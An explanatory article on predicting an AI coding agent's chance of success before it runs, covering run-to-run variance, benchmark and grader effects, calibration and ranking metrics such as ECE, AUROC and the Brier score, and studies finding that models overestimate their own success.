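# Predicting whether an AI agent will succeed at a task before it runs

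## What does it mean to predict an agent's success before it runs?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that works on a task over many steps by reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next action. Agents often fail, and failed attempts cost money. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that for three models, the median failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one. Pre-run prediction means estimating an agent's probability of success before it takes its first action, while someone can still decide whether to pay for the attempt. Most of the direct research dates from late 2025 and 2026 and deals with programming tasks, where a computer can check the result.

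### One issue, ten runs

A coding agent's task might be to resolve an issue on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. An issue is a written report of a bug or a request for a change. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project's code, and it has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. A language model on its own only outputs text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools (a command line, perhaps a file editor) and standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The scaffold also runs the model's commands in a loop, returning the results each time. "Agent" here means the model and the scaffold together, as it does in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

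A run is one complete attempt at a task. Papers also call it a trial, a rollout or a trajectory. When the run ends, a grader determines whether it passed. The grader can be a person or another language model, but for coding tasks it is usually a set of tests, which are small programs that execute the patched code and check its behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 issues from Python projects that many papers on this topic use, a patch passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed.

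An agent's success probability on a task is the share of attempts it would pass if it made very many. If the agent attempts the issue ten times and passes seven, the estimate is 0.7, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 0.9.

The same agent, given the same instructions, can pass a task seven times and fail it three times because a language model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random, and a small early difference can send the run down another path. Turning the randomness setting to zero does not remove this variation, since rounding errors and the way servers group requests still vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that runs of one agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The share of tasks a single agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0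 percentage points depending on which pass through the benchmark was counted.

If an agent succeeds at a task in seven of ten runs, a pre-run estimate is a guess at that 0.7 success rate. It can't identify which three runs will fail, because nothing distinguishes the runs before they start.

### What the number belongs to

A predicted success probability, such as 0.7, applies to a specific combination of agent, task, budget and grader. Changing any of them means estimating a new probability.

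The model changes fastest, so an estimate made for one set of agents can be useless within months. In February 2026, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues) reported success rates of 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. By October, Claude Opus 5 had solved 99.4% of a repaired version of the same benchmark in tests by Dan and colleagues. The repairs explain part of the increase, but OpenAI had estimated that about 30% of the original tasks were broken, too few to account for a gap of more than 60 points.

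Scaffolds also affect success, though how much is less settled. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks under one scaffold and 34.9% under another. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds a median spread of 15.6 points among models that appear on the SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two scaffolds. The scaffold doesn't account for all of that spread, because different teams made the submissions at different dates, and even repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points. When Dan and colleagues ran three models under three scaffolds in matched conditions, two models' scores moved by less than 2 points and the third's by 7.5, but the tasks were nearly saturated, which left little room for movement. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a scaffold can also change which tasks a system solves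 without improving its overall score, which can make a prediction about a single task wrong.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment on the effect of token budgets. They gave a small open model 136 program-repair tasks, four runs each. It solved 73.5% under a loose cap of 40,000 tokens and 53.5% under a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts at a fix. Even trivial differences in the scaffold can shift the success rate. Adding one irrelevant sentence to the system prompt, about the task being part of a batch of evaluations, raised success under the tighter cap by 7.2 points.

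Changing the grader can change an agent's score even when the agent's work stays the same. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, django-10973, from the web framework Django, the fix has to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Graders can also wrongly fail runs. Dan and colleagues traced 44 failed runs to a grader that could not apply its tests when the agent had edited the same file. After they repaired the grader, no run failed that way.

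Passing tests is a narrow kind of success. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, although these agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their patches after feedback. If an agent has a 0.7 probability of passing the tests, the probability that it will produce a patch someone will use is therefore considerably lower.

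### Why a benchmark average says little about one task

The base rate is the average success rate over a set of tasks. It is the best prediction for someone who knows only that a task comes from the set, but it may be far from the success rate of every task in it. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two Django tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973, the password task, once. The average is 50%, which is 40 points too low for the first task and 40 points too high for the second.

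The same thing happens across whole benchmarks. Devstral-2 scored 63.5%, but Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that it would solve 49.1% of tasks in all of five attempts and 76.2% at least once in five. That leaves about a quarter of the tasks that it would fail every time, and another quarter or so where the result depends on the run. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Low averages are no more informative. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in which they keep building on their own code. It reports that Gemini 4 Argon passed 10.1% of its runs but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, while 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model.

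The number of tasks that look uncertain depends partly on how many times the agent attempts each one. If an agent's success probability on a task is $q$, the chance of seeing both a pass and a failure in $r$ runs is $1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$. For the issue with $q = 0.7$, that chance is 42% with two runs and 97% with ten. Two runs will therefore agree 58% of the time, which makes the task look certain to succeed or certain to fail. With ten runs per task on 500 tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found mixed results on 41% of tasks for one model and 35% for another. On most tasks, all ten runs ended the same way, and a predictor that could tell in advance which way those tasks would go would be right about them nearly every time. On the rest, even a predictor that knew the exact success probability would still get many individual runs wrong.

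### What the predictor has to go on

The success probability is a fact about the agent and its task, but an estimate of it also depends on what the predictor knows. If the two Django issues read alike to somebody who has only their text, that person should estimate 0.5 for both. Somebody who opens the code might see why the agent will probably fail on one of them, and estimate 0.1 for that issue and 0.9 for the other. Both predictors' estimates are reasonable given what they know.

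At minimum, a predictor has only the task description. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models only this information when asking for their "in-advance" confidence on 1,140 short Python tasks. They had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning because a reasoning model can solve a short task before it states its estimate, in which case the estimate is not made in advance.

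Kaddour and colleagues gave their predictor more access. It was itself an agent that could search the project's files and change history, but it could not edit anything, execute code or run tests. They restricted it so that it would reason about the task and not anchor on a half-finished solution of its own. A user with a real issue can give a predictor the same access.

Some studies also use the reference solution and the tests. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) compared predictors with and without them. On SWE-bench Verified, a predictor using only the problem statement reached an AUROC of 0.786 (a measure of how well estimates rank successes above failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Adding the project's code, the tests and the solution raised it to 0.845. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the same additions raised it only from 0.789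 to 0.799. Benchmark designers have all of these materials, but a user with a live bug doesn't have the solution.

Part of the advantage probably comes from knowing how the work is graded, which has little to do with how difficult it is. Dan and colleagues found that in 141 of 731 tasks, the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions never stated. In one task, the tests accepted an application's name only without its ".app" ending, and every agent failed until engineers added this rule to the instructions. A predictor that had only the task description could not have foreseen that requirement.

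### From P(IK) to P(IS)

Research on this kind of self-prediction began with question answering. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), the "probability that I know", which is the chance that the model will answer a given question correctly. The model makes this prediction before it proposes an answer. For the true value, they sampled 30 answers to each question from the model and calculated the share that were correct. If 20 were correct, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which pushes the prediction towards two thirds.

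Strictly, P(IK) predicts a success rate, not knowledge. The paper credits Owain Evans with an example: a model that picks integers between 1 and 100 at random will get "name a composite integer" right about three times in four. A more serious doubt is whether P(IK) reflects what the particular model can do or only how hard the question is for any model. The team tested this on two models with the same architecture but different training data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model gave higher estimates on the questions it alone answered correctly, but the gap was small (0.463 against 0.408 for one model, 0.477 against 0.409 for the other). That is some evidence of self-knowledge, but it also suggests that much of what the models had learned was how hard questions are in general.

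Kaddour and colleagues carried the idea over to agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed":

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) := P(\mathrm{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

Here $t$ is the task, $M$ is the underlying model, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available when the estimate is made. For a pre-run estimate, $\mathcal{I}$ contains the issue and the read-only project. The same formula covers estimates made during or after a run, when $\mathcal{I}$ also includes the work so far or the finished patch. The word "I" is a little loose, since the agent that gives the estimate and the agent that does the work share a model but can have different prompts and information. The formula omits the scaffold, budget and grader, which the experiment holds fixed, so anyone who uses the estimate in another setting has to check that they still apply.

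### Log-odds, and four ways to get an estimate

Several methods use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success. For $p = 0.7$, the odds are about 2.33 and the log-odds about 0.85. The logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, converts log-odds back to a probability, so $\sigma(0.85)$ is about 0.7. Log-odds can take any value, and zero means an even chance, so methods can add and subtract terms freely and still get a probability between 0 and 1. Item response theory, a method from the study of exams, sets the log-odds of success equal to the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty.

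The methods fall into four families. The most direct is to ask a language model for the probability of success, as Barkan and colleagues did. Another is to fit a statistical model to the results of earlier agents and apply it to a new task or a new agent, as Ge and colleagues did. A task's difficulty for people, such as the time a skilled person needs, can also be used to estimate its difficulty for the agent. The fourth method is to read the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes the task. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a weighted sum of these activations to predict success before the model writes anything.

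## How can one tell whether the estimates are good?

One failed run is only weak evidence against an estimate of 0.7, so judging a predictor takes many estimates and their outcomes.

To see how the usual measures work, suppose an agent attempts ten tasks once each and solves four. Before the runs, predictor A gave every task a 0.4 chance of success. Predictor B gave 0.9 to each of the four tasks the agent solved and 0.7 to each of the six it failed. In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of tasks, $p_i$ is the estimated chance of success on task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the agent solved task $i$ and 0 if it failed.

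### Calibration and overconfidence

Estimates are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. Of the tasks that got an estimate of 0.7, for instance, the agent should solve about 70%. Formally, for every value $s$ that the predictor uses,

$$P(y = 1 \mid p = s) = s$$

The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. In 15 of them the forecast chance of rain was between 40% and 49%, and it rained 8 times (53%), so those forecasts were slightly too low. By the same test, predictor A is calibrated, because it gave ten tasks a 0.4 chance of success and the agent solved four of them. Predictor B is not, because the agent solved every task that B rated at 0.9 and none that B rated at 0.7.

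The simplest summary of such errors is overconfidence, the mean estimate minus the actual success rate:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

B's mean estimate is 0.78 and the success rate is 0.40, so B is overconfident by 38 percentage points. A's overconfidence is zero. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. A predictor that gave 0 to the four solved tasks and 2/3 to the six failed ones would also have zero overconfidence, even though it gave every failed task a higher estimate than every solved one.

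Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling. It sorts the estimates into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and averages the size of the gap in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m \rvert$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ is the number of tasks in bin $m$, $\bar{y}_m$ is their success rate and $\bar{p}_m$ is their mean estimate. A's ECE is 0, and B's is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46. B's ECE is higher than its overconfidence of 0.38 because its estimates were slightly too low on the solved tasks, and ECE adds that error while overconfidence subtracts it. ECE therefore doesn't show whether a predictor is too optimistic or too pessimistic. For this reason, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports overconfidence alongside ECE.

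ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With only two bins, split at 0.5, all of B's estimates fall into the same bin and its ECE drops to 0.38. Very narrow bins can instead make ECE too high. If a bin contains a single task, its success rate can only be 0 or 1, so even a correct estimate of 0.7 will look wrong by 0.3 or 0.7. Silva Filho and colleagues also point out that a predictor can get an ECE of zero by giving the base rate every time, as predictor A does.

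### Discrimination and AUROC

Predictor A is no help to somebody who has to choose between the ten tasks. What it lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher estimates to successes than to failures. The usual measure is AUROC. It compares every solved task with every failed one and counts how often the solved task had the higher estimate, with ties counting half. If $S$ tasks are solved and $F$ failed,

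$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{SF}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{solved}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{failed}} \left( \mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j] \right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. B gets all of them in the right order, for an AUROC of 1. A ties on all of them and gets 0.5, the same as guessing. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of successes above a cut-off against the share of failures above it, as the cut-off moves.)

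AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. If B divided all its estimates by 100, it would give solved tasks a less than 1% chance of success, but its AUROC would still be 1. Milder versions of this happen in practice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC on 894 patients was 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its estimates implied.

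An AUROC of 1 is usually out of reach, even for a predictor that gives every task's exact success probability. One agent solved one of the two Django tasks nine times in ten attempts and the other once in ten. No pre-run estimates could be better than 0.9 for every run of the easier task and 0.1 for every run of the harder one, yet Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that these estimates get an AUROC of 0.90. It falls short of 1 because one run of each task had the less likely outcome and because runs of the same task have tied estimates. Pooling several agents makes AUROC even harder to interpret, since a predictor can raise it just by giving stronger agents higher estimates.

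### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A loses 0.36 on each solved task and 0.16 on each failure, for an average of 0.24. B loses only 0.01 on each solved task but 0.49 on each failure, for an average of 0.298. B therefore scores worse than A, even though B ranks the tasks perfectly and A gives them all the same number. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition, because Brier's original 1950 version sums over both outcomes and gives values twice as large.

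*Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) shows how to split the score into a calibration term and a refinement term. Group the tasks by the estimate they received, and let $q_k$ be the estimate for group $k$, $n_k$ its size and $\bar{q}_k$ its success rate. Then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} n_k (q_k - \bar{q}_k)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} n_k\, \bar{q}_k (1 - \bar{q}_k)$$

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures how mixed the outcomes are among tasks with the same estimate. B's score of 0.298 comes entirely from miscalibration, so replacing its estimates of 0.9 with 1 and those of 0.7 with 0 would bring the score to zero. A's score of 0.24 comes entirely from mixed outcomes. Because A gave every task the same estimate, replacing that estimate with another number can't lower the score. Recalibration, which adjusts estimates using past outcomes, can therefore fix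 a predictor like B but not one like A.

A predictor that always states the base rate $b$ gets a Brier score of $b(1-b)$. That is 0.25 when the agent solves half the tasks and 0.09 when it solves a tenth, so a low score on a very hard benchmark may take no skill at all. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats this value as the benchmark that a useful forecast has to beat. The scaled Brier score builds the comparison in:

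$$\text{scaled Brier} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Brier}}{b(1-b)}$$

The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for predictor A and −0.24 for predictor B. Real agents can do worse than B. In an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, and its pre-run estimates had a Brier score of 0.33. Estimating 0.35 for every task would have given a better Brier score, 0.23.

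Log loss is the main alternative:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i) \right]$$

A gets 0.67 and B gets 0.76, so the order is the same here. Log loss differs mainly in how heavily it penalises confident mistakes. The penalty for a failure is 1.2 after an estimate of 0.7, 4.6 after 0.99, and infinite after exactly 1, while the Brier score never penalises a single mistake by more than 1. The difference matters for language models because some of them give estimates near 100% all the time. In the same experiment, Gemini 3 Pro's pre-run estimates averaged 99%, and it solved 22% of the tasks.

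### Why honest estimates score best

Suppose a predictor believes that a task's success probability is $q$ but considers stating some other number $p$. With probability $q$ the agent passes and the Brier penalty is $(1-p)^2$. Otherwise it is $p^2$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The predictor cannot change $q(1-q)$. The other term is smallest, at zero, when $p = q$, so the best policy is to state what one believes. With $q = 0.7$, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.9, and 0.30 for stating 1.

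Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score and log loss are both proper, but some reasonable-looking scores are not, such as the unsquared distance between estimate and outcome. With $q = 0.7$, the honest estimate has an expected penalty of 0.42 under that measure, while an estimate of 1 has a penalty of only 0.30. Training or selecting predictors by it would therefore produce overconfident ones. AUROC doesn't favor honest estimates over any others that put the tasks in the same order.

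### One run is a noisy target

The leftover term $q(1-q)$ is the part of the Brier score that comes from chance. Separating it from the predictor's own error would require knowing $q$, and researchers can only estimate $q$ by running the agent repeatedly. The success rate from $k$ independent runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{k}}$$

If an agent's true probability of success on a task is $q = 0.7$, the standard error of its observed success rate is 0.46 with one run and 0.14 with ten. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 84 runs of the same task.

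Bjarnason and colleagues note that most researchers run an agent once per task. This is enough to score a predictor over many tasks, because the luck averages out, but it doesn't show how much of the score was luck. If each of the ten tasks in the example really had a 0.4 chance of success, A's estimates would be exactly right and B's perfect ranking would be a coincidence. Someone who picked four of the ten tasks at random would have a 1 in 210 chance of picking the four that were solved.

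Repeated runs reduce this noise. If one compares an estimate with the success rate over $k$ runs instead of with a single outcome, the expected squared error becomes $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)/k$, so ten runs remove nine tenths of the noise, but a handful still leaves a good deal. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated how well past success rates could rank runs on tau2-bench, a set of tool-use tasks in areas such as retail and telecoms, with about four runs per task. The median AUROC was 0.954 when the rate included the run being predicted and 0.855 when it didn't. The first figure is too high because each run's own result is used to predict it, and the second is too low because about three runs give a poor estimate of the rate. The real ceiling for pre-run estimates on those tasks is somewhere in between.

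### Why a hundred tasks give a vague AUROC

The number of tasks limits precision too. If a predictor's estimates have nothing to do with the outcomes, its AUROC will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S+F+1}{12\,SF}}$$

If estimates were pure guesses with no ties, their AUROC would have a standard error of √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)), where m is the number of successes and n the number of failures. This is a special case of a formula that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use. With 35 successes and 65 failures, the standard error is 0.061, so pure guessing would give an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62 about 95% of the time. GPT-5.2-Codex's pre-run estimates on 100 tasks with that split had an AUROC of 0.62, and Kaddour and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.5, with 27 successes, had an AUROC of 0.64 and an interval of 0.49 to 0.78. Both results are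 compatible with useful discrimination and with almost none.

The 35 × 65 = 2,275 comparisons provide so little information because they aren't independent. Each success appears in 65 of them, so if one success moves by chance from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the AUROC shifts by 1/35, or about 0.03. The number of cases of the rarer outcome limits the AUROC's precision, and this becomes a bigger problem as agents improve and failures become rare. An agent that solves 99.4% of 700 tasks, the success rate that Dan and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 5, fails only about four. The standard deviation is then 0.145, larger than with 100 tasks and a more even split.

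Overconfidence is much easier to measure than discrimination. GPT-5.2-Codex was overconfident by 35 points, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. The 100 tasks it was tested on are enough to show that its estimates were too high, but they leave its discrimination in doubt. Measuring AUROC to within 0.05 of its true value takes around 500 tasks, split evenly between successes and failures. The 1,140 tasks that Barkan and colleagues used would narrow the margin to about 0.03.

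### Which measure suits which decision

Someone with ten tasks and money for four runs only needs a ranking. B's four highest estimates are for the four tasks the agent solves. A gives no reason to prefer any task, so the four would have to be picked at random, which would yield 1.6 successes on average. AUROC is the right kind of measure for this use, and B's inflated estimates don't affect which tasks are chosen.

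Deciding whether each run is worth its cost is different, because the user has to compare the estimate with that cost. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a run costs $c$, so that a run is worth buying when its probability of success $p$ is greater than $c$. If $c = 0.5$, A's user skips every task and gains nothing. B's user buys all ten runs, pays 5, gets 4 back and loses 1. With B's ranking and calibrated estimates, the user would have bought only the four good runs and gained 2. At $c = 0.8$ the miscalibration does no harm, because the cost falls between B's two estimates and the user buys only the four good runs. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) makes the same point about deciding whether to hand a task over to a person, which depends on the probability itself and not only on the rank.

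A failed run wastes $c$, and skipping a run that would have passed forgoes $1 - c$. The Brier score is proportional to the average of these losses over all values of $c$ between 0 and 1, while log loss gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use the old result about the Brier score to match measures to decisions. They recommend the Brier score or log loss when decisions are independent and the cost is uncertain, and AUROC when there is a quota of unknown size. Critics object that the Brier score averages over costs nobody would ever face, and Flores and colleagues propose a version that covers only a plausible range.

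Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct at a cut-off of 0.5, so using it means assuming that $c$ is exactly 0.5. A, which always predicts failure, is right on six tasks, and B, which always predicts success, is right on four. These scores are a poor summary of two predictors with such different uses, but accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three 2024 conferences that Flores and colleagues surveyed.

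Barkan and colleagues found that calibration can matter more than discrimination when failures cost money. They offered language models a series of contracts that each paid $1 for solving a programming task and took away $1 for failing it. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, but they chose poorly because those estimates were too high. Several models, including the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first. Their AUROC had barely improved, and most of the gain came from declining more contracts.

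## Can a model be asked for its own chance of success?

The easiest way to get a pre-run estimate is to show the task to the model that will do the work and ask how likely it is to succeed. This requires no records of earlier runs or access to the model's internals, so anyone who can use the model can do it. In the experiments of 2025 and 2026, the estimates were consistently too high, often by more than 30 percentage points, and gave only some information about which tasks the agent would solve.

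### From the prompt to a number

Barkan and colleagues used a very simple prompt. They told the model that it would see a Python problem and should only predict whether it could solve it, not solve it. They also warned that it might have to solve the problem later, and that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. They included this warning to encourage careful estimates without telling the model outright to avoid overconfidence. They then gave it the problem and asked for its likelihood of solving it in a single attempt, as a percentage between 0% and 100% with no other text. In a separate conversation, they had the same model write code for the problem and used the benchmark's tests to determine whether it succeeded.

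*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) covers longer tasks, in which an agent uses a command line to do things like configure a system or process data. The prompt contains the task's instructions and asks for the chance of success as a number between 0 and 1. Because the answers vary, the researchers asked five times per task and took the mean.

In both of these experiments, the model gets only the text of the task. The read-only predictor of Kaddour and colleagues explores the project first, then gives a number from 0 to 100 with a short reason. For a task to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser, it gave 45%. The main risk it named was that the agent would need the exact name of a setting inside Chromium (the software underneath the browser) and had nowhere to look it up. This concern is sensible, and a predictor would have trouble identifying it from the task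 text alone.

These prompts contain a lot of information about the task but very little about the agent. The prompt in *Blind Spots* includes the fact that the agent works in a terminal environment but not which scaffold will run the commands, which matters a lot for small models. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, solved 43% of one benchmark's tasks with the main experiment's scaffold and 25% with another, OpenHands. The model's estimates would have been the same for both scaffolds because the prompt would have been the same.

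### Estimating a short task can mean solving it

With hidden reasoning switched on, a model may solve a short task before estimating its chance of success, so the estimate can take about as much compute as the attempt it was supposed to help decide on. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero for models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rightly count this as a significant limitation, because the results describe these models with reasoning switched off, which is not how most people would use them on a hard problem. A few hundred words of reasoning about a task's difficulty might improve the estimate without solving the task. The experiment can't show whether it would, though when the same team left reasoning on for longer tasks, the reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others.

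The problem is smaller for longer tasks, because the agent has to open files and run commands to find out what is wrong. A predictor with read-only access could still work out a patch in its reasoning, but couldn't test it.

Even when tasks are very hard, a model can solve some of them while it is still predicting which ones it can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of resolving in one or two sessions, and to give a probability for each. It solved two while still making the list. The researchers excluded those two from their analysis, as well as six that other people had already solved and five with faulty statements, leaving 87.

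### How high the estimates are

Every Llama, GPT and Claude model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success on the 1,140 Python tasks, despite the warning about costly mistakes. The models in the other experiments did the same on longer and harder tasks. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines across about four files and a run can take 15 minutes. Suvarna and colleagues used 100 command-line tasks from the TBLite benchmark. They compared GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, with two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work.

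| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Mean estimate | Brier score | Brier score of the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 35% | 70% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 27% | 64% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
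| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 10% | 62% | 0.35 | 0.09 |

None of the seven models matched the base rate's score in the last column, although GLM-5.2 came close. (Stating the base rate does take past results, which the models had to do without.)

The errors are also almost entirely overestimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, the expected calibration error equals the overconfidence (0.35 and 0.77 respectively), which can only happen if no bin of estimates was noticeably too low. The estimates on the conjectures were also too high in every bin.

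In the TBLite rows, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Most of this difference comes from how often the agents fail, since their mean estimates lie within 9 points of each other while their success rates differ by 31. The rows therefore don't show that the large model, GLM-5.2, predicts its own success better, and it gave the highest estimates of the three. Under a different scaffold GLM-5.2 solved 84% of TBLite, and the same estimates would then have been nearly right on average.

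Overconfidence is a weak measure of self-knowledge when the agents being compared differ in skill. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates would have been about right for Claude Opus 5, which solved 99.4% of the repaired benchmark, but they would still have barely distinguished hard tasks from easy ones.

The models do give lower estimates for harder tasks, however. Suvarna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 harder command-line tasks. Tmax-9B's success rate was 24 points lower there than on TBLite, and its mean estimate was about 22 points lower. The other two models' estimates also fell by nearly as much as their success rates, so overconfidence grew by only 2 to 3 points. The estimates were too high on both sets, but the models could evidently tell from the descriptions alone that the Terminal-Bench tasks were harder.

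### Whether higher estimates go to the tasks the agent solves

A model can recognize that a whole benchmark is harder without being able to tell which of its tasks it will solve. Most of the models in the Python experiment had an AUROC above 0.5, so they did better than guessing at ranking tasks. Barkan and colleagues found no trend toward better ranking in newer and more capable Llama and GPT models. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general capability, and AUROC tended to rise. The fall in overconfidence could partly reflect better programming, for the reason that applies to GLM-5.2. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of improving self-prediction, because solving more tasks doesn't automatically raise AUROC. But the trend covers only a handful of models, and most of the Claude models ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

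Barkan and colleagues did not compare the models with human programmers, but they point to an earlier experiment by Cash and colleagues with trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures. In that experiment, language models ranked their own answers about as well as people did, or better. The AUROCs were similar to those on the Python tasks, so human performance may not be a very high standard.

On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.62 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.64, but 100 tasks were too few to show whether either model could usefully rank tasks by its chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC was only 0.53, which is unsurprising because it put its chance of success close to 100% every time, so its estimates barely distinguished one task from another. Kaddour and colleagues did not test a predictor without access to the code, so it is unclear whether reading the code helped.

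Of the exact AUROC values published for these experiments, the highest is 0.71, for the conjectures. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved 3 of the 61 problems it had rated below 70% and 6 of the 26 it had rated at 70% or more. That difference is useful to a mathematician choosing which problems to use compute on, even though the estimates implied that the model would solve about 54 of the 87 problems and it solved 9.

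The AUROC of 0.71 is uncertain. With only 9 successes among 87 problems, guessing gives an AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the result is about two standard deviations above chance. The successes also weren't independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. The model had chosen the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. This probably exaggerates its overconfidence, because selecting the highest estimates also tends to select the problems the model overrates most. However, the estimates were for one or two sessions, and they were still too high after the model had worked on the problems for almost three weeks with parallel copies of itself and access to the literature.

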